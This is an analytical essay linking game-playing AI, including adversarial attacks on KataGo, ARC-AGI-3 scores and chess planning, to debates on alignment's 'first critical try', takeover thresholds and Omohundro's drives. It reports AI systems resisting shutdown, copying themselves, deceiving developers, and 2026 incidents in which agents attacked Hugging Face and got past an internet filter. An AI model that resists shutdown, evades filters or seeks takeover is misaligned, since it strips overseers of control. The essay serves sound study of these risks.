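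The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests can't show whether current versions still lose this way. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer program had the same weakness, so changing the type of network alone is unlikely to fix it. Shin Jin-seo's win in July 2026 is weak evidence about this flaw, because he apparently won by ordinary good play with his two-stone handicap.

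### A frozen opponent

The attackers succeeded because they could play KataGo again and again without it changing between games, and each loss used up only computing time. What they learned from their copy of KataGo also worked against other opponents. Pelrine used it against a bot that his team didn't run, and the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against. An opponent that learned from each defeat would have been harder to attack, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a defence.

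How these results apply to AI safety depends on who can replay. Developers testing an AI system are in much the same position as KataGo's attackers, because they can run a copy thousands of times, restore it to an earlier state and change one word of its instructions. A hostile AI system could not practise on a frozen copy of humanity. In this respect replay favours people, though only with systems that are safe to run. Once a company releases a system, its users can also try one request after another until they find one that gets past its safeguards.

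### The claim that powerful AI allows no replay

Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of this claim in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that people have to get alignment (giving an AI system goals that are safe for people) right on the "first critical try". This is the first time people run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. The try is critical because failure would prevent any further attempt.

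Yudkowsky thinks that people with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which alignment ideas work. He also accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems. But they can't let a system do lethally dangerous things and correct it afterwards, so they have to train it where mistakes are survivable. Its good behaviour then has to carry over to conditions where mistakes are fatal.

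He expects some problems to stay hidden until then. A system has to be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers about its goals. Other systems may behave well only because they have no realistic chance of taking over, and stop once they have one. Developers could try to provoke such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still work on a more capable system.

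Yudkowsky also believes time is limited, because he expects several other groups to be able to build an equally dangerous system within about two years of the first. A time limit is a separate difficulty from a critical try. People who spotted an approaching asteroid early enough could launch a mission, watch it fail and launch another before the asteroid arrived. If they instead built a shield close to the Earth, they wouldn't find out whether it worked until the asteroid hit it.

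### Space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2026 because he thought critics kept mistaking it for the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier systems. He suggested calling the difficulty the "irretrievability problem" and illustrated it with two space probes and a war.

In November 1982, after NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it new software to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. Since the lander could receive corrections only through its antenna, the engineers permanently lost contact with it. Yudkowsky argues that a way of correcting mistakes can itself fail. Developers who plan to switch off or retrain a misbehaving AI system depend on still being able to do so.

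NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators think fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers on Earth, but none of this fully reproduced 11 months in space.

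The Maginot Line was a chain of fortifications that France began building in 1929, based on its experience of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected any attack there to be slow enough for them to bring up troops. In 1940 the German army came through faster than the French had planned for, and France fell within weeks. The invasion was gradual, with one unit crossing after another, but France had no time to learn from the first units and build new fortifications before the rest arrived.

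Some readers pointed out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. A project that allows no second try can therefore succeed, and in war a side only needs to make fewer fatal mistakes than its enemy. The Viking example has a different weakness, because testing the update on a replica might have revealed the error before anyone sent it. Readers also disputed the account of the Maginot Line. They said its purpose was largely to push a German attack north through the Low Countries, and that French war games had suggested an attack through the Ardennes might succeed. If so, French commanders ignored a useful lesson from a safe rehearsal.

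An AI system that tried to take over might also get only one chance, because people might shut it down for good if it failed. But another system might try later, whereas people could not recover from a successful takeover.

### What earlier failures can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the 2022 list, Paul Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that people can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. He expects trial and error to provide a lot of feedback about which methods work, as it does in ordinary research and development. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, adds that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

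Yudkowsky says he never claimed that nothing could be learned, and he is right, since the 2022 list says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from less powerful systems. But he thinks developers are very unlikely to succeed with present methods, so he must believe this information falls far short of what they need. Christiano thinks it could be much more useful.

### When a try becomes critical

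In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Whether a failure would be final is therefore a separate question from how likely it is. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough.

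For Carlsmith, the critical try comes when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then, people can rely on the systems being unable to take over, but afterwards they depend on the systems choosing not to. He distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage.

| Type of advantage | What would have to be true | How people might avoid it |
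|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other agents | Spread power widely and strengthen defences |
| Coordination | Several agents could take over together and are able to coordinate | Rely less on AI agents as guards, and stop agents from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if several agents sought power at around the same time, even without coordinating | Very difficult, because blocking coordination isn't enough |
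| Long-term correlation | People would lose control if several agents sought power independently over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI agent is ever able to take over, but this could give AI agents more and more power as a group. For example, people might need a superhuman AI system to defend them against a superhuman AI hacker. The agents might then be able to take over together even if none could do so alone.

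Agents could also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster might give many of them a better chance of success. One agent's visible attempt might prompt others to join in, because they want a share of the gains or because they expect to be worse off if the attempt fails.

If one AI agent escapes and another escapes six months later in a different country, people have time to deal with the first escape and learn from it. But if a single agent can take over by itself, people may never have a failed attempt to study.

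Carlsmith adds that there may be no sharp boundary. Developers might build a series of systems, each somewhat more likely to succeed at a takeover than the last, without knowing when they had reached the first critical try. Surviving that try would not end the danger, since more powerful systems could follow. Suppose the first such system has a 2% chance of causing a final disaster. If the risk then falls to 2%/n for the nth system, the total risk over fifty systems is about 9%, and it keeps growing towards certainty as people build more. If it falls to 2%/n², the total never exceeds about 3.3%, however many they build. Safety methods therefore have to improve fast enough to keep the total risk low as the number of dangerous systems grows.

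A commenter on Carlsmith's post objected that people could lose control before any AI system had a decisive advantage. As AI became more capable, people could gradually lose their role in important decisions, until they could no longer stop a process that was going badly. It would then be hard to identify a single try that people had to get right.

### Do many tries come first?

Some critics reject the phrase "first try." They point out that fairly general AI systems already exist and are far too weak to overpower humanity. If abilities keep growing in small steps, developers will have many chances to align such systems before one becomes dangerous. A system that did end human control would then be more accurately called the last try than the first.

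This is a good argument against the idea that the first general AI system decides everything. It is less effective against Yudkowsky's claim, because by "first" he means the first system at a dangerous level, however many weaker ones came before. He compares the situation to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test, because a clear-headed thief would return the ten dollars and wait for the billion.

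Small steps in ability would help because the last safe system would be very similar to the first dangerous one. But even a small step could change a system's behaviour considerably if it turned a hopeless takeover attempt into a promising one. The number of earlier tries therefore matters less than whether systems behave the same way once they have a real chance of taking over.

### How far the lessons transfer

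Yudkowsky and his critics agree that people can learn from survivable failures and that some failures might not be survivable. They disagree about how much of what people learn from survivable failures will still apply when a failure would be final. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a dangerous system could have ten different fatal flaws, and that people find and fix each one through earlier work with probability t, independently of the others. The chance that none remains is t^10.

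| Chance of fixing each flaw beforehand | Chance that no fatal flaw remains |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% |

More testing raises the chance of finding a flaw, but only if the flaw can appear in a test. Suppose there are ten flaws, and each independently has a 10% chance of appearing only when a takeover is possible. The chance of success then can't exceed 0.9^10, or about 35%, without some other way of finding such flaws. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and flaws with a common cause might disappear together, which would improve the odds. But two people can agree that tests reveal most flaws and still disagree greatly about whether it is safe to proceed.

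The KataGo experiments give some direct, mostly discouraging evidence about transfer. KataGo's defenders had exact copies, clear results and as many harmless defeats as they wanted, but each repair left the program open to a slightly different attack. However, the attackers could also retry as often as they liked after every repair. An AI system that has to deceive its developers might get fewer chances, especially if they keep records and investigate each failure. That would put the developers in a better position than KataGo's defenders.

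Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could also help by revealing a dangerous plan before the system acts on it. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay placed much hope in it because it could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026, developers had several survivable failures to learn from. For instance, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This fits what Christiano and Marks expected, since systems misbehaved in ways people could detect and study before any could take over the world.

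Learning about one failure did not prevent the next. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. It also shelved the planned release of a new model after internal tests showed, before the public could use it, that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

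These incidents can't settle how well the lessons will transfer, because people detected and survived all of them. They also can't show how many failures went unnoticed. A better test would be to apply the repairs from one incident to a more capable system and check whether kinds of failure they weren't designed to stop also become rarer. If so, Christiano's optimism would have stronger support. If developers kept finding new variations, as KataGo's attackers did, they would have good reason to stop before building a system whose failure they might not survive.

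## Known and fixed rules

KataGo's attackers could build on what they learned because the rules of Go stayed the same between games. Fixed rules also let a player learn without playing. A chess player can work through a knight sacrifice in their head, and if they apply the rules correctly, they will imagine exactly the positions that would arise on the board. The world has no equivalent set of known rules, and much of it is hidden from view, but people who worry about a powerful AI system's long-range plans often assume it could foresee events similarly well.

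### Why looking ahead works in chess

A chess engine has an exact model of the game. It calculates the position that follows any legal move without error, so the twentieth position in a line is as accurate as the first. The engine may evaluate that later position incorrectly, and it can't predict with certainty which reply the opponent will choose, but it can list every possible reply.

The engine is also given the position of every piece. In Kriegspiel, an old chess variant, players can't see each other's pieces and rely on an umpire's announcements. A player looking ahead has to consider every arrangement of enemy pieces that fits what the umpire has said.

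Chess players also take turns. The position stays the same while one of them thinks, and the opponent can't move twice in a row. Outside games, prices change and rivals act while a planner is still deciding, so a careful plan may be out of date by the time it is ready.

### How errors add up

Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and the planner predicts the result of each step correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, the plan has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of success. Even a fourteen-step plan would fail more often than not.

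Sensible planners look at the result of each step and plan again from there. If each prediction is right with probability 0.95, and replanning recovers from a wrong one with probability r, each step goes well with probability 0.95 + 0.05r.

| Chance of recovering from a wrong prediction | Success of a 20-step plan | Success of a 50-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 8% |
| 50% | 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 82% | 61% |
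| 95% | 95% | 88% |

Replanning can't rescue a plan from a mistake that nobody can undo, such as NASA's faulty update to Viking 1.

When errors are independent like this, a planner who is wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 5% can make plans about ten times as long at the same risk. Better prediction helps much less in a chaotic system such as the weather, where small errors grow. Suppose errors double every day, and a forecaster starts with an error a thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast lasts about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend it by only about ten days.

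### The argument against "3-dimensional chess"

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that long-range planning in the real world is mostly like forecasting the weather. They use "three-dimensional chess" to mean strategies too elaborate for people to follow, such as a queen sacrifice justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. They accept that AI systems will surpass people at many skills, including hacking and parts of science, and that some systems might pursue long-term goals. But they doubt that such a system would have a decisive advantage over people who use AI for short-term tasks.

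Barak and Edelman use "short-term tasks" to mean those that produce something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect both firms to benefit greatly from the AI engineers, but the AI chief executive to add little, because beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

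They also expect long-range planning to be hard to train. If a system gets a reward only for completing a long series of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, it will complete 20 actions 36% of the time but 100 actions only 0.6% of the time, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess has few legal moves and its positions can be replayed.

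Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker. On Swedish army entrance tests, men who became chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2. They infer that long-range jobs depend less on processing information. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms. All these men also fall within the ordinary human range, so the data can't show what a much larger difference in ability would do.

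One reader replied that an AI system needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a big advantage, while the essay's title implies that none exists. That complaint about the title is fair, but the system would still have to recognise such a strategy without being able to test it.

Another reader disputed the division between short-term and long-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces, well before anyone knew whether it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. Good software engineers also plan far ahead, while many companies plan mainly for the next quarter. This objection is more serious, because Barak and Edelman want people to rely on powerful AI systems with only short-term goals. If the best engineering requires long-range planning, systems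 without it may not be powerful enough.

Long-term planning is also possible without much forecasting. Someone who saves money does not need to know what will happen in ten years. Resources and a quick response to events help in most possible futures, and they help more when the future is hard to predict. A conflict might also end quickly, for example through hacking, which Barak and Edelman count among the skills where AI will be strong. They answer that people would have AI tools for defence, but this is reassuring only if those tools are as good as the attacker's and already in use.

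Chess is a discouraging example of people and machines working together. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything.

### Long tasks since then

Training by reward had achieved little outside games when Barak and Edelman wrote, in the days of GPT-3. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, an adventure game that takes most people tens of hours, using only images of the screen. The model also won Slay the Spire, a card game that involves a lot of chance.

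These systems act, look at the result and plan again, so they don't need a flawless plan at the start. Their success is good evidence that AI can complete long tasks. It is weaker evidence that AI can handle chaos, because Pokémon's rules are fixed, players have described them at length online, and a lost battle rarely ends the game. OpenAI's agents still need frequent human help with research tasks that take less than a day. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI system can choose a better ten-year strategy than a person with good advisers.

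### Hidden cards and hidden rules

Programs handle some kinds of missing information about a game much better than others.

| What the player knows about the rules | Examples | What looking ahead can do |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are known | Chess, poker, StarCraft | Calculate exactly, or average over what is hidden |
| The rules are hidden but fixed | ARC-AGI-3 | Very little until the player has worked out the rules |
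| The rules change during play | Chess in which the rook suddenly moves differently | Mislead the player until they notice the change |
| Nobody has a complete list of moves | War, business, politics | Cover only the moves that somebody has thought of |

Poker players can't see each other's cards, but they know the rules. In Texas hold 'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs. Suppose staying in costs 50 chips, the pot already contains 100, and the player can win only if the opponent is bluffing. The player gains 100 chips if the opponent is bluffing and loses 50 otherwise, so staying in gains chips on average if the chance of a bluff is above one in three. Because the rules are known, the player knows exactly which probability to estimate, even if the estimate is poor.

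StarCraft is harder because players see only the areas near their own units and everyone acts at once in real time. Programs still reached a high professional level. War also differs from chess in these ways, but hidden information and the lack of turns don't by themselves protect people from a more skilled opponent.

A real conflict has hidden information, no turns and no complete list of moves. The laws of physics don't change, but nobody can list everything they allow people to do. A new weapon, a forged order or a supplier who changes sides may be a move that the other side never considered. More computing power lets an engine search more of the chess tree, but no planner, however intelligent, can search a branch that is missing from its model. The side that is better at inventing moves therefore has an advantage, and that side could be the AI system.

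### Discovering the rules in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of 135 small video games that test how well AI systems can discover hidden rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves while the player is thinking. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

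The foundation says humans can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level on their first encounter with it. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48%.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI system's actions)²

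The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release, 0.50%. Official tests stop after about five times the human number of actions, so even a system that solved every level at the last moment would score about 4%. Opus 4.6 must have failed most of the levels, so the harsh formula does not explain its low score.

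It is less clear that the models failed because they couldn't discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents five text games that follow the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.40%, cleared every level of all five. The public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores, and the text versions lack some of the spatial puzzles. But the result suggests that the grids caused much of the difficulty.

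The foundation had argued against this explanation. With a human-designed strategy, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game, so the model could evidently read the grid. On another game, the same help left it at 0%. Most likely, both vision and reasoning caused problems, in proportions that varied by game.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes a long history, which is called compaction.

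OpenAI explained in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at several settings for how much the model reasons before it moves.

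| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with a good memory and the lowest reasoning setting than with a poor memory and the highest reasoning setting. This makes sense when the task is to discover rules, because the evidence for a rule is spread over many earlier moves.

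Early press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that these scores came from different harnesses and that its own first report had made the same mistake. The Standard score is the right measure of progress since March, and a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is remarkable. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking.

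With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games. People are still much cheaper, since Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

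In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with moving guards, including one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra had in effect written out the missing rules, and could then look ahead much as a chess engine does.

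AI systems can now work out the rules of some games for themselves, quickly and with few wasted moves. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes comfort in the real world's lack of instructions. But in these games the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

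### When the rules change during play

A player who has worked out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game can rely on them until the game ends. Some researchers think this makes such tests too easy. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) observes that people adapt easily to "house rules", the small changes families make to board games, but that such changes can make a trained program fail badly. It proposes a program that keeps an explicit description of the rules and can revise it. In early tests, this program adapted faster than an ordinary learning program.

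*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes games in which the effects of moves, the rewards and even the set of available actions can change at any point without warning. In the middle of a chess game, for instance, the rook might start moving like a bishop. An engine that was told about the change could still generate legal moves, although it would overvalue the rook. If it wasn't told, it would plan moves that were no longer possible.

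Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Poker has two more familiar kinds of uncertainty: the chance in the deal, and what players have yet to learn about how good their actions are. Players can still calculate odds under both kinds.

Suppose an action has always worked 95% of the time, and a player thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the rules have just changed so that it never works. After one failure, bad luck is still about fifty times as likely as a rule change. After three failures in a row, a rule change is about eight times as likely as bad luck, and the player should look for new rules. This calculation depends on the player's initial estimate of one in a thousand. Under Knightian uncertainty, the player can't make that estimate, because there is, in Keynes's words,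 "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

A useful test has to keep some things stable, because no player could learn from experience if everything could change at any time. Samothrakis and colleagues suggest training a program on ordinary chess, then testing it on chess variants and finally on a different game such as poker or backgammon. The program would see only five to ten demonstrations of each new game and would have no simulator to search with. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) similarly proposes games in which a player has to notice that something has changed, correct its model of the game and perhaps choose a new goal.

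Astra's success weakens the 2024 paper's case for doubting that current methods can cope with unfamiliar games, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether they can cope when the rules change during play. A simple test would be to swap two controls halfway through a level and count how many moves people and AI systems waste before they adjust.

### The Gardner test

Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a test that is almost the reverse of ARC-AGI-3. The AI system receives the full rules of an unfamiliar game in plain English, but only when play begins, and must then play well without breaking any of them. The article calls this the Gardner test, after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. The test builds on existing competitions in which programs receive the rules in a formal language.

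One of Gardner's games is reverse tic-tac-toe, where the first player to get three in a row loses. This one rule change calls for a different strategy. The starting player can avoid losing by taking the centre and then always playing in the square directly opposite the opponent's last move. Neither player can then complete a line through the centre, and any other line the starting player completed would mirror one the opponent had already completed. A program that had only memorised good moves for ordinary tic-tac-toe would not find this strategy.

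The article argues that AI systems that can follow new rules exactly would be safer in areas such as finance and military operations. The test would help find systems that ignore or misread instructions. But a developer could make any system pass the rule-following part by adding a program that blocks illegal moves, which is easy in a bounded game. Military rules of engagement require judgment about what counts as a threat, and no program can check that judgment the way it can check a chess move. A system may also follow rules in a test because it gains nothing by breaking them.

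### Moving only on a six

All of these tests give the AI system unlimited time for each move, and none of them measures what happens when one side acts much faster than the other. *The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a chess variant. An AI system plays White, and a human and a second AI system play Black together. Before each Black move, the human rolls a die. On a six, the human may move the queen or pass. On any other roll, the AI partner moves, and it may move any piece, including the queen. The die represents the AI partner's greater speed by giving it about five turns for each of the human's.

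If the human tells the partner to win no matter what, the partner may treat the human as the team's weak point and block in the queen so that it can do no harm. The human could still make any legal queen move on a six, but the queen would have few legal moves, none of them important.

One commenter objected that the die adds chance to a game that has none, which makes it harder to think about. Players would have to weigh every line of play by the odds of a six. Letting the human move on every sixth turn would represent the same difference in speed.

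That is correct if the variant should represent only speed, but the die also changes what the AI partner has reason to do. With a fixed schedule, it could leave the queen free for five turns and make it harmless just before the sixth, but with a die it has to keep the queen harmless all the time. The human also can't count on getting a turn when it matters, since twelve rolls have about an 11% chance of producing no six. People who supervise a fast AI system may likewise be unable to choose when they step in, so the die is a reasonable addition, though the post presents it only as a stand-in for speed.

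The same commenter doubted that the partner would shut the queen in, because Black would then be playing without its strongest piece while White still had its own. That seems right if the two sides' AI systems are equally strong. If Black's AI partner were much stronger than White's, it could still win without the queen, as Leela can against most people.

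## Whether a chess program wants to win outside the board

The AI partner in *The Queen's Dilemma* could keep its human teammate from interfering, but only by making legal chess moves. It could not, for example, hide the die. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that a capable enough chess robot would go further and resist anyone who tried to unplug it, even if its only goal was to play good chess. His critics answer that, for a chess program, winning is defined only on the chessboard. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different machines in mind.

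### Omohundro's chess robot

"Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" Omohundro (2008) asks at the start of *The Basic AI Drives*. He thinks such a robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. In a talk about the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. He then asks which actions those would be. With the wording he later used in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the steps are roughly these:

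1. The robot's only goal is to play good chess.
2. If somebody turns it off, it plays no chess, so it should keep itself on.
3. More resources would help it play better, so it should get more of them.
4. Copies of it could play more chess, so it should make copies.
5. If somebody changed its goal, it would play less chess, so it should resist the change.
6. Nothing in its goal counts against doing these things, so it will do them.

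Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because a system will act on them unless something counteracts them. A system can have them without fearing death or being hostile to people.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies the argument to a reassurance that roboticists often give nervous onlookers: "We can always unplug it!" A robot that foresees being unplugged has a reason to prevent it. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. The same robot would break into computers for their processing power and rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It would also copy itself to many places, so that losing one copy mattered less.

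The argument depends mostly on three assumptions. The robot has to know about things beyond the board, such as the plug and the person reaching for it. It has to be able to act on them. And its goal has to cover what happens beyond the board, including future games.

The last assumption depends on the exact wording of the goal. A robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible has a reason to stay switched on forever, but one whose goal is to win only the current game has no such reason once the game is over. A robot whose goal is never to lose could refuse to play. Omohundro discusses a robot that stores a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number directly without playing chess.

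He allows for other exceptions. A system with the goal of turning itself off has no reason to stay on, though he thinks such goals are irrelevant to most real systems. A system may also accept a change of goal if the alternative is worse. For example, a chess robot that would otherwise be scrapped should agree to spend half its time on checkers.

### From "would help" to "will do"

Staying on would plausibly help the robot play chess, but that doesn't show that it would resist being switched off. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds the same gap in the reasoning of a well-known statement by Nick Bostrom, another philosopher. Bostrom observes that some things would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, an idea called instrumental convergence. But chess clubs don't rob banks to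 buy new boards, even though the money would help, because their members care about other things and would probably get caught.

Omohundro's robot cares about nothing else, because he described it that way. It could still get caught.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to show exactly why an agent will take an action that would help it reach its goal. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a toy model in which an agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off before it does so, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference, and calls this "a simple mathematical observation".

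Suppose the human interferes with probability ε. The agent gets its coffee with probability 1 − ε if it leaves the human alone and with certainty if it presses the button, so it should press the button even if ε is 1%.

This assumes that pressing the button has no downside. Suppose it takes one step of time, and the agent values coffee one step later at a fraction γ of coffee now. Pressing is then worth γ, and not pressing is worth 1 − ε. With γ at 0.98 and ε at 1%, the agent does better to leave the human alone. A button that might fail, or that might bring other people running, would have a similar effect. Russell's model shows that an agent can have a reason to resist without any survival instinct, but not that resisting is usually the better choice, since that depends on numbers he was free to choose.

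He also wrote the human, the off switch and the button into the model, so the agent has information about them from the start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical". In their own formal model, they likewise gave the agent a world full of resources and the means to take them. Neither model shows how a program that has information only about chess would learn about anything else.

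### Russell's real-world chessboard

Russell had used the coffee robot before, in his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He warned there that careless designers could leave humanity in "a kind of global chess match" against superintelligent machines, "with the real world as the chessboard".

Russell's image has the skill and opposed aims of chess but no list of legal moves, so the machine can disable its off switch. He therefore dismisses the idea that "we can just switch them off", because a superintelligent machine would think of that too. He also doubts that people could confine such a machine behind a firewall and let it only answer questions, since nobody has yet built a firewall that reliably keeps out ordinary humans.

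Both replies are reasonable for a machine that understands its operators and can affect them, but they don't apply to Stockfish, which anyone can switch off even when it is winning.

Russell doesn't think intelligence alone makes a machine resist being switched off. As a remedy, he proposes a robot that aims to satisfy human values but is unsure what they are. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it disables its off switch and carries out the plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone, and the human stops the plan whenever it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by keeping the switch working.

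The benefit comes from the human knowing something the robot doesn't. If the human decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, the expected value falls to 6 − 10e, which is no better than disabling the switch once e reaches 40%. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing from the switch. Omohundro's chess robot is certain in this way, so his argument depends on the kind of goal the machine has as well as on its capability.

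### The search-space objection

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejects the chess example altogether. It first denies that present AI systems have goals. On its account, people want the chess program to win, and the program just carries out a procedure they wrote. The essay then sets this objection aside, because engineers often find it useful to talk as if programs had goals, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance.

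The main objection is about the search space, the set of possibilities a program examines. A chess program's search space is the game of chess. Its designers defined winning within that space, so winning has no meaning outside it. The author concludes that a chess program couldn't step outside the game to win even with unlimited computing power, because the idea makes no sense "by definition".

Ordinary chess engines don't seem to want to win outside the board. If Stockfish had a thousand times as much computing power, it would look further ahead, but it would still search only chess positions, which don't represent anything outside the game, such as the computer's power supply.

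A chess program can, however, affect things that its search does not represent. Suppose engineers let training adjust how much memory an engine uses, and the operating system closes other programs when memory runs short. Training would favour settings that use more memory, because they win more games, and the engine would cause other programs to close without representing them. This is a real hazard, but a programmer can fix it with a memory limit, and the engine would not look for a way around the limit.

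The Utrecht author anticipates the objection that a program could have a wider search space, and replies that this begs the question, because people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its chess opponent.

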